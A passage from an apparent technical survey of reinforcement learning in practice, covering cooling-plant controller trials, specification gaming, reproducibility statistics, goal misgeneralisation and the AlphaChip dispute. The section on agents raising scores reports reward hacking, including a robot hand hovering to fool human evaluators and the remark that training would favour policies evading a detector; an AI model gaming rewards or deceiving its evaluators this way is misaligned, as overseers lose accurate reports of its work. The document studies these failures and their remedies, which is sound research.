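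Luo and colleagues ran BCOOLER and the sequence of operations on alternate days, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has seven days, each also ran on every day of the week over a two-week period. They excluded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's choices could still affect the plant. They then grouped hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the amount of time in it.

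Each test lasted about three months. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the sequence of operations at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept readings within their limits about as often. Rawat attributes the 9% saving to the university and the 13% saving to the commercial complex, following the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites.

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance, but Luo and colleagues give no margin of error for the two savings, and the difference between 9% and 13% may be partly chance. Each controller ran for roughly 45 days at each site, and neighbouring days tend to have similar weather, so there were fewer independent comparisons than five-minute readings.

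BCOOLER's measured savings grew during the tests, and Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They could not separate these causes or measure the benefit of any one part of the design. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity and the work could be divided in more ways. The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so average savings over a whole year could be quite different, particularly in a hot climate.

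The measured savings may understate what a typical plant would gain, because Trane had tuned the old rules before the test. They may also overstate the total saving, because the reward covered only the chiller plant's energy. Warmer water can make a building's fans work harder, and any extra electricity they used would not have counted against BCOOLER.

The comparison between Lazic and colleagues' learned controller and the PID controllers shows how strongly conditions can affect the result. Costs here are in the units that the learned controller was designed to minimise:

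| Entering water | Server load | PID controllers | Learned controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C or below | 70% or below | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5 °C | 70% or below | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| 20.5 °C or below | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |

Over all conditions, the learned controller's cost was 18% lower in these units but only 6% lower in dollars. The controller had minimised a mathematically convenient approximation of the electricity and water bill, which exaggerated the saving. A second version, which controlled the air temperature at the servers directly, cost about 9% less in dollars than the PID controllers. Lazic and colleagues call this a potential saving that needs longer experiments to confirm.

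### Limits that conflict and equipment that changes

An experienced manager can usually tell whether something is wrong by looking at a plant. The managers at the Trane sites had never had to write down every such judgement in advance as an inequality, which was much harder. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action, so it handed back control. Others were stricter than the plant needed. The team found some of these when the old rules called for actions that BCOOLER would have chosen but was not allowed to take. Trane and the team then relaxed those limits.

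The BCOOLER team wrote rules for one important decision, how many chillers to run, and left most of the other settings to the networks. To prevent wear, a chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours. Turning one off therefore requires a forecast of whether the others can meet the demand for cooling for two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The plants also changed during use. Dirt and mineral deposits make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drift, then jump when someone recalibrates them. BCOOLER learned to allow for some of this drift. In one case, the limit was 45 °F at the main supply pipe's sensor, and a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than that one. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet the limit.

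That saved energy, but it also made the policy depend on an error in the chiller's sensor. If an engineer corrected the sensor, the chiller would send out water at 47 °F at the same setpoint until BCOOLER adapted or the fallback took over. Routine maintenance can therefore cause a form of distribution shift.

### Use after the trials

Researchers writing in 2026 describe limited adoption in buildings. Rawat treats the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, write that advanced control of heating and cooling, including RL and MPC, has seen little real-world use, partly because decision-makers doubt that savings from simulations will appear in real buildings and last.

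There is good reason to doubt some published field results. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings. Only 34 of the papers described control of a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly allowed for heat flowing between the controlled rooms and their neighbours. In a simulated example, a controller lowered the temperature in a quarter of a building over five cold days and cut that area's heating cost by 18%. But heat flowed in from the other rooms, which therefore cost more to heat, and the saving for the whole building was only 1.5%. The Trane tests avoided this particular error because BCOOLER controlled the plant that supplied the buildings.

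The evidence for data centres is less clear. The 2026 review of data-centre energy reports that very large operators have deployed neural models to tune cooling setpoints and detect unreasonable operating conditions. But a model that helps choose setpoints is not necessarily an RL controller, and its deployment alone does not show how much energy the operators save.

Luo and colleagues saw the work needed at each new site as an obstacle to wider use. They had found no ready-made RL algorithm that worked without major changes, and most of their changes required knowledge of cooling equipment. But a checklist of the faults they had tracked down at the first site (stuck sensors, missing readings and mismatched units) sped up the same work at the second.

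## Agents that raise the score without doing the task, 2016 to 2022

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and no direct reward for progress. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing each pass to hit them as they came back, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

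This was specification gaming, also called reward hacking. The training algorithm had worked properly, but OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with a fast finish. Rewards used in industrial plants can have similar gaps. The Trane cooling controller's reward, for example, left out the buildings' fans.

### Why circling can pay better than finishing

Suppose that finishing a simplified race takes 20 steps and earns 200 points at the end, after which the race is over. Circling earns 10 points every 5 steps for as long as the agent continues. With γ = 0.99, finishing has a return of 200 × 0.99¹⁹, or 165 points, and endless circling has a return of 196. Training will favour circling. Several changes to the reward, the game or the discount factor reverse the order:

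| Change | Return from finishing | Return from circling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 196 |
| Finish worth 250 points | 207 | 196 |
| Targets do not reappear | 165 | 10 |
| Every step costs 1 point | 147 | 96 |
| γ = 0.95 | 75 | 36 |
| γ = 0.80 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Lowering the discount factor γ to 0.95 makes finishing worth more than circling, because it reduces the total value of the endless later targets more than the value of the finish. At 0.80, circling is worth more again, because the finish is too far away to count for much. Finishing is worth more only when γ is between about 0.85 and 0.987, and a longer course would change that range.

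The larger finish bonus could fail too. If the agent learned to circle in 4 steps instead of 5, circling would be worth 246 points, more than the bonus. Whether a reward is safe therefore depends on the game's layout and the agent's skill as well as the scoring rule. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the CoastRunners boat would have circled forever on a track without a lagoon.

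### Where the fault can lie

Researchers disagree on how to classify these failures. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses six categories. Dharna and colleagues use two, flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment, and say the boundary between them is fuzzy. A designer looking for the fault has four main places to check: the reward, the game program, the simulated physics and the judge of success.

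The score used as the reward in CoastRunners was a faulty proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wanted. Similarly, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one turned the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*).

Sometimes designers know they need a proxy. Winning the dungeon game NetHack means retrieving an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents do this too rarely to learn from it, so researchers train them on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues describe how many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there.

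The best-known Q*bert result came from a bug in the game. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained Atari players with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of a network and combine those with the highest scores. This method is an alternative to the RL algorithms described earlier, but it also searches for whatever raises the score. In the best of three training runs, the final network exploited the bug and averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The best run's scores had a standard deviation of 433,050, far above their mean, so a minority of very high scores must have accounted for most of the average.

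The software that connects an agent to a game can also be at fault. In early experiments with StarCraft II battles, rewards rose and the researchers thought training was working. When they watched the games, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where they had control. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them.

OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, walls and ramps, and the agents found several ways to exploit the simulated physics. At first the space had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. OpenAI enclosed the space and penalised agents for leaving it. The agents also learned the kind of strategies OpenAI had hoped for. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that the hiders learned to build shelters from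 boxes after about 25 million games, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million.

Later strategies relied on flaws in the physics. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground, so the seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the shelter. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it would pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

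Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, found enough bugs of this kind in evolutionary computing to give them their own category, "unintended debugging". Strange movements can also arise when the simulated physics is correct. In one of their cases, a six-legged robot moved quickly by turning upside down and keeping its feet off the ground. In a 2024 experiment, Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell over, and the humanoid learned to drop to the ground and push itself along with its hips.

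A simulator that learns from data can contain errors that no programmer put there. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent learned to stop the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs by moving in a way that would not have worked in the real game. Engineers who train an industrial plant's controller in a model face the same risk, because training can lead the controller towards situations in which the model is wrong.

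The last kind of fault is in how success is judged. In a 2017 experiment, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand, all shown from the same angle, and chose the clip in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

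### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms.

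The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is no longer safe once the robot can choose at random. For example, one robot might always clean the attic, while another cleans the bedroom and kitchen on 90% of days and does nothing on the rest. The proxy gives the first robot a higher score, 1 against 0.9, but the second robot's true reward is higher, 1.8 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may use any stochastic policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The same holds when only policies close to the best are considered. However, useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour.

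This theorem shows that a designer cannot expect to prove a simplified reward safe for every possible policy. However, the definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking, and add that researchers had usually been able to avoid it with some care.

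*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the strict test "clearly too restrictive" and uses a reference policy instead. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. Whether a behaviour counts as hacking therefore depends on which reference policy is chosen. For example, the circling boat does worse than a human who finishes the race, but no worse than an untrained agent that never finishes.

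### Sudden drops in more capable agents

A better training algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the agents' networks, and measured the true reward separately.

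The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of those, it fell suddenly when the network passed a certain size, because the policy's behavior changed. In one traffic task, the aim was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. With smaller networks, the controlled car merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little. With larger networks, it stopped on the ramp, which avoided slowing them.

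A policy can raise the average speed of traffic by keeping one car from merging. Suppose nine cars travel at 100 km/h, and a tenth would slow all ten to 85 km/h if it merged. If the tenth car stays parked, the average speed is 90 km/h, so the proxy improves even though one driver never completes the trip. Anyone who tested only the smaller networks would not have seen this policy.

The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, including cases where hacking occurred. A designer therefore cannot rule out hacking by checking that the two usually rise together.

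Pan and colleagues chose the flaws, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. One of the five failures is also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took cost as the true reward, but many patients would call it a success.

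### What the catalogues leave out

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind keep a public list of examples of specification gaming, which had about 60 entries in April 2020. They combined existing lists and accepted contributions from other researchers. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 more, 16 of which had not been documented before.

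These collections are good evidence that the failures happen and how, but they can't show how often, because they don't count the agents that behaved as intended. Striking cases are also overrepresented, because researchers usually treat an ordinary loophole as a bug and fix it. Cases that nobody noticed are missing too. The StarCraft researchers discovered their case only by watching the games, as the rewards had looked fine.

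Skalse and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues, and Dharna and colleagues all cite the same example, the CoastRunners boat. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures, also lists it and labels its timing "Post-deployment", although it was a laboratory experiment. Someone who counted entries without reading them could mistake the experiment for a failure in commercial use.

### Remedies and where they stop working

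Designers often add small rewards along the way to make a difficult task learnable. This is called reward shaping, and it can create the kind of loop that trapped the boat. Potential-based shaping avoids this danger. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose φ is minus the distance to the finish and, for simplicity, γ = 1. An agent that moves from 8 steps away to 5 steps away earns 3 points and loses them when it drifts back, so going in a circle earns nothing. If the reward added points for progress but subtracted none for retreat, the agent would earn 3 points for every such circle.

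When γ is below 1, the intermediate potentials still cancel. Over T steps, the shaping rewards add γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀) to the return, and this amount depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that rewards of this form never change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping prevents the extra reward from creating a new loophole, but it leaves any loophole in the original reward open. In the simplified race, the boat starts 20 steps from the finish, so shaping adds 20 points to the returns for both finishing and circling. Circling still scores higher, with 216 points against 185 for finishing.

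*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated cleaner trained in a room of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The reward came from a sensor that could not distinguish clean floor from dirt under a rug. With potential-based shaping, the cleaner learned to cover dirt and put none in the bin.

Osei then trained a new agent with penalties for covering dirt and for ending the episode with undelivered dirt. This agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. The penalties may not explain all of the improvement, because the new agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning, which the first agent did not have.

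A hard cap on tricks can give a stronger guarantee than a penalty. In Osei's room, every improvement in the sensor reading comes from either a delivery or one of the two tricks. If the rules allow at most one trick per episode and the reading improves by 3, the cleaner must have delivered at least two pieces. Osei proved this bound but did not train an agent under a hard cap. The proof also requires a complete list of tricks, which is possible in a room of 25 squares but much harder in a commercial game or an industrial plant. OpenAI's new boundary in hide-and-seek ended one exploit, but the agents then found others.

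Human feedback avoids the need to write down the whole task. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling. But people can reward only what they can see, as the robot hand showed. Feedback can also fail when a network learns to predict people's judgements and then stops receiving new ones. Pan and colleagues cite Atari experiments in which agents trained against such a frozen predictor eventually got high predicted scores and low real ones. Further feedback can correct these errors as they appear. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimised for a reward repaired in this way does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy.

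Some loopholes are easy to close once found. In a 2024 project on the game Pokémon Red, Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly different screens. It began exploring again after Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new.

Automatic checks could look for gaming on a larger scale, but so far they have been unreliable. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one of five tasks. If a detector's warnings were used as part of the reward, training would also favour policies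 that evade the detector.

In a method called PAIRED, an agent called the adversary designs challenges that its partner can solve and a third agent, the learner, cannot, so that the learner has something useful to learn. When researchers tried this on simulated robots, the adversary appeared to tell the other two agents apart. It made the task easier for its partner and pushed harder against the learner, which raised its reward without producing useful challenges. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers never fully established how the adversary recognised them.

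## Results that others could not repeat and skills that did not carry over, 2017 to 2026

In the Q*bert experiment, the best of three training runs with the same settings scored more than ten times as much as either of the others. Large differences between runs are also common in deep RL. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and its random actions. A published average of a few runs may therefore be due to luck.

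### Ten runs of one algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, to train a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah to run. They trained it ten times with the same settings but different random seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves were clearly different, and a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Researchers would normally take that as strong evidence that the two groups used different algorithms.

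Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the groups will differ more in some splits than in others. The experiment therefore shows that comparing two groups of five runs can mislead, but not how often it does. The risk applied to most of the field, since *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some papers had also averaged only their best few runs.

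Results also depended on the code and the size of the network. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, and the average final returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. With PPO, changing the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units lowered the return from 2,201 to −1,180. A new algorithm can therefore appear to beat an old one because its inventors compared it with a weak version of the old one.

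### Ranges and the interquartile mean

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, allowing only two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small samples from the results to see how much a typical published score could vary. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, but measuring the median score across games with little uncertainty would take 50 to 100. Few groups had the computing power for that many, because even five runs on the full-length Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days of GPU time.

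Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the small number of runs and reporting a range instead of a single score. They calculate the range with a method called the bootstrap. With ten runs, a computer draws ten scores at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. If there are several games, it draws separately from each game's scores. The method worked well with ten runs, but with three it gave ranges that were too narrow.

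They also recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores. Suppose three algorithms each have ten training runs on one task:

| Algorithm | Scores of the ten runs, in order | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 560 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 10, 70, 70, 70, 70, 80, 80 | 45 | 70 | 51 |
| C | 50, 50, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 70, 70, 70 | 61 | 60 | 61 |

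A quarter of ten runs is two and a half. The IQM therefore leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores and gives the next one at each end half weight. For C, this is (30 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 35) / 5 = 61. (*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of weighting for three runs.)

Each measure ranks a different algorithm first. A has the highest mean because one run scored 560, while its other nine runs average 38. B has the highest median because the median does not depend on how badly its four worst runs failed. C has the highest IQM and is probably the best choice for someone who can train only once. A bootstrap would also have shown how heavily A's mean depends on one run, since about 35% of the random draws would miss the score of 560 and the range for the mean would run from roughly 30 to 200.

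The IQM can also hide very poor runs. If C's two worst runs had scored 0 instead of 50, its IQM would still be 61. That is acceptable for comparing algorithms, but an engineer who has to run a plant with one policy needs to know about those two runs. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores, which would show them.

When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published claims, many looked weak. For one set of games, they estimated the probability that an algorithm would beat the older one it was said to improve on in a randomly chosen game. The probability was often only 50% to 70%, and in one case 40% to 50%. Some papers had also changed how scores were calculated. The published result for an algorithm called CURL came from a method similar to reporting the highest score reached during training, which benefits from lucky fluctuations. When Agarwal and colleagues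 calculated the scores of an older algorithm, DER, in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

Henderson and colleagues recommended significance tests, but Agarwal and colleagues advise against them, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show the size of a difference and people often misread it. Both groups favour confidence intervals.

### New levels of the same game

Repeating the training shows whether an algorithm works consistently, but not whether the agent can handle a new situation. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the most common RL benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing. An agent could therefore do well by memorising its environment.

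Cobbe and colleagues built a game called CoinRun, in which a program generates as many levels as the researcher wants. The character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. Agents trained on between 100 and 16,000 levels, with the same total amount of practice, or on an unlimited supply. They then played new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs, for a network with three convolutional layers and for a deeper one:

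| Training levels | Three-layer: training levels | Three-layer: new levels | Deeper: training levels | Deeper: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, a three-layer network and a deeper one both solved almost all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network needed 4,000 training levels to score within two points of its training score on new levels, and the three-layer network needed 16,000. The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In a simple maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

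When agents had only 500 levels to train on, several techniques improved their results on new levels, such as covering random parts of the picture with coloured rectangles. The most effective was adding randomness to the agent's actions during training, which probably makes a memorised sequence of moves less useful.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 easy levels or 500 hard ones and then plays levels from the generator's full range. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), leading algorithms such as PPO do significantly worse on new levels in all 16 games.

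These are fairly mild tests, because the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. When a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine, the physics can change as well.

### When the coin moved

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that has learned to seek the coin behaves the same as one that has learned to run right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the ordinary game, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

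Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which an agent in a new situation gets stuck or dies. It also differs from specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high score from a badly chosen reward, as the CoastRunners boat did. The CoinRun reward was correct, and the agents earned little of it once the coin had moved. Langosco and colleagues argue that pursuing the wrong goal can be more dangerous than losing skill, because a competent agent can do more damage than one that is stuck.

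A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, since the coin often lay on the route. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and carried on past it.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level rather than simply running right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. However, the critic's estimates of the return were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The actor had learned to run right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall instead of the coin.

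It is hard to predict which stand-in for the intended goal an agent will learn. In another experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They picked the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

Langosco and colleagues use an agent's behaviour to test whether it has a goal. They compare how well two hypotheses predict the agent's path: that it is heading for some goal, and that it follows a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, a policy that went to where its target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, against 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

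Varying the goal's position during training can prevent the failure. Thousands of different CoinRun levels did not help while the coin stayed at the end, but placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents kept relying on location until the target had appeared across quite a large area.

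The water tank's controller could have the same problem. If electricity was cheap only at night throughout training, the controller might learn to pump at night rather than when the price is low. A new tariff with cheap power at midday would then raise the bill, even though the reward was correct and the controller received the price as an input.

### Google's chip layouts

A dispute over chip design shows how difficult an industrial RL result can be to check. A chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and up to millions of small standard cells. Macro positions affect the chip's wire length, speed and power use. Google's RL agent, later named AlphaChip, places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a conventional method then arranges clusters of cells around them. The reward is the negative of a "proxy cost", which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion.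 The final quality is known only after other software has completed the layout.

In *Nature* in 2021, Google researchers claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures. They also reported better results than two automatic methods, the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique, makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some worse layouts to avoid getting stuck.

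The strongest evidence on Google's side is that the company uses the method. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that AlphaChip laid out 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of Google's TPU chips, and 7 in a data-centre processor. They argue, reasonably, that Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar chip project to defend a research paper. They also describe a blind internal trial in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13–4 with three ties and another 15–1 with four ties. However, Google has not published the layouts, and licence terms prevent it from publishing comparisons with commercial tools.

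A group led by chip-design researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from Google's partly open code and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing and human designers did better. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had not tested the method properly:

- They had not pre-trained the agent on other chip blocks, which Google considers its main advantage. On one open design, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6.
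- They had used 26 parallel processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- They had stopped some training runs too early.
- They had tested older chip technologies, of 45 and 12 nanometres, when Google's were below 7.

Most of these objections to the first study were serious. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to address them in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, revised in late 2025. They started from the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024, doubled the recommended length of training, used 256 data-collection processes, and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept 8 GPUs, citing Google's advice that this was enough with the right batch size. On Google's public test design, their runs achieved a better proxy cost than Google's published reference, which suggests that they were running the method correctly.

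Simulated annealing still had the best proxy cost in six of nine cases. It gave shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases but worse timing in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wires in almost every case.

One large processor design, in the 45-nanometre technology that Google objects to, shows the differences in more detail. Lower is better in every column. The commercial tool's wire length is set to 100, and the timing column adds up how far signals miss their deadlines:

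| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Timing shortfall (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 143 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 125 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 116 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 100 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 112 | 322 | – |

Simulated annealing had the best proxy cost and the worst timing, while the human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. On this design, the proxy cost that AlphaChip was trained to reduce was a poor guide to chip quality, so annealing's better score is weak evidence that it produced a better layout. Goldie and colleagues dispute an earlier study by the San Diego group of how well the proxy predicts final quality. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

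The critics' case is stronger because others can check it using the public test designs and scripts. But most of the training runs used a single seed, so small margins may be due to chance. The file for Google's own 7-nanometre design also lacked the information needed to measure timing, and Google's released model may be weaker than the ones it trains on its own chips.

*Nature* investigated the 2021 paper and published an addendum in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues say the journal upheld their work, and quote it as finding "little that actually needs correcting". Cheng and colleagues describe the addendum as a clarification of the methods and results. Even if Google's account is right, clearing the paper of serious error would not show that AlphaChip beats a well-tuned annealer or a current commercial tool.

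Both sides could be largely right. AlphaChip may have improved on the layouts of Google's engineers, and annealing might have done so with less computing. Cheng and colleagues wrote that neither the data nor the code was fully available in November 2025. The missing code includes the parts that calculate proxy cost and place cell clusters. The most useful evidence would be the 20 blocks that Google used for pre-training and a set of TPU blocks for testing, with the final measurements for each method. If the blocks are too sensitive to publish, a neutral group could run annealing and a commercial tool on them inside Google, with a fixed time limit and several seeds.

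### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no systematic audit of RL papers from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much practice has improved overall. Some papers have adopted the newer methods. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports interquartile means with bootstrap ranges and tests whether the differences between methods could be due to chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also reports such ranges, and tests generalisation by having Atari agents play modified versions of their games.

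Two papers cannot show what most researchers do, and careful papers are easier to find because they name their methods. In 2026, Rawat still described sensitivity to random seeds as a reproducibility crisis. His summary of the HalfCheetah study by Henderson and colleagues lists two algorithms they did not test, TD3 and SAC.

The cost of training remains an obstacle to repeating experiments, especially for the most prominent systems. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, and repeating that ten times to measure the variation in results would be hard to justify. The evidence for agents of that size usually comes from one trained policy, so there is little basis for judging whether the same method would work again.

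## Moving a policy from a simulator to a machine, 2017 to 2026

Engineers have trained policies in simulators and then used those policies to control a robot hand, stratospheric balloons, a fusion experiment and a table-tennis robot. In each case, they had to correct the simulator's errors or train a policy that worked despite them.

### Where the simulator and the machine differ

*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) attributes the sim-to-real gap to differences in dynamics, sensors, friction and delay. It adds that wear or a change of load can later degrade a policy that worked at first.

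OpenAI ran into most of these problems when it trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) compared the real hand with the simulated one under the same commands, and the joints moved visibly differently. The two outer joints of each finger bent by about the same amount in the simulator, but on the real hand one bent before the other.

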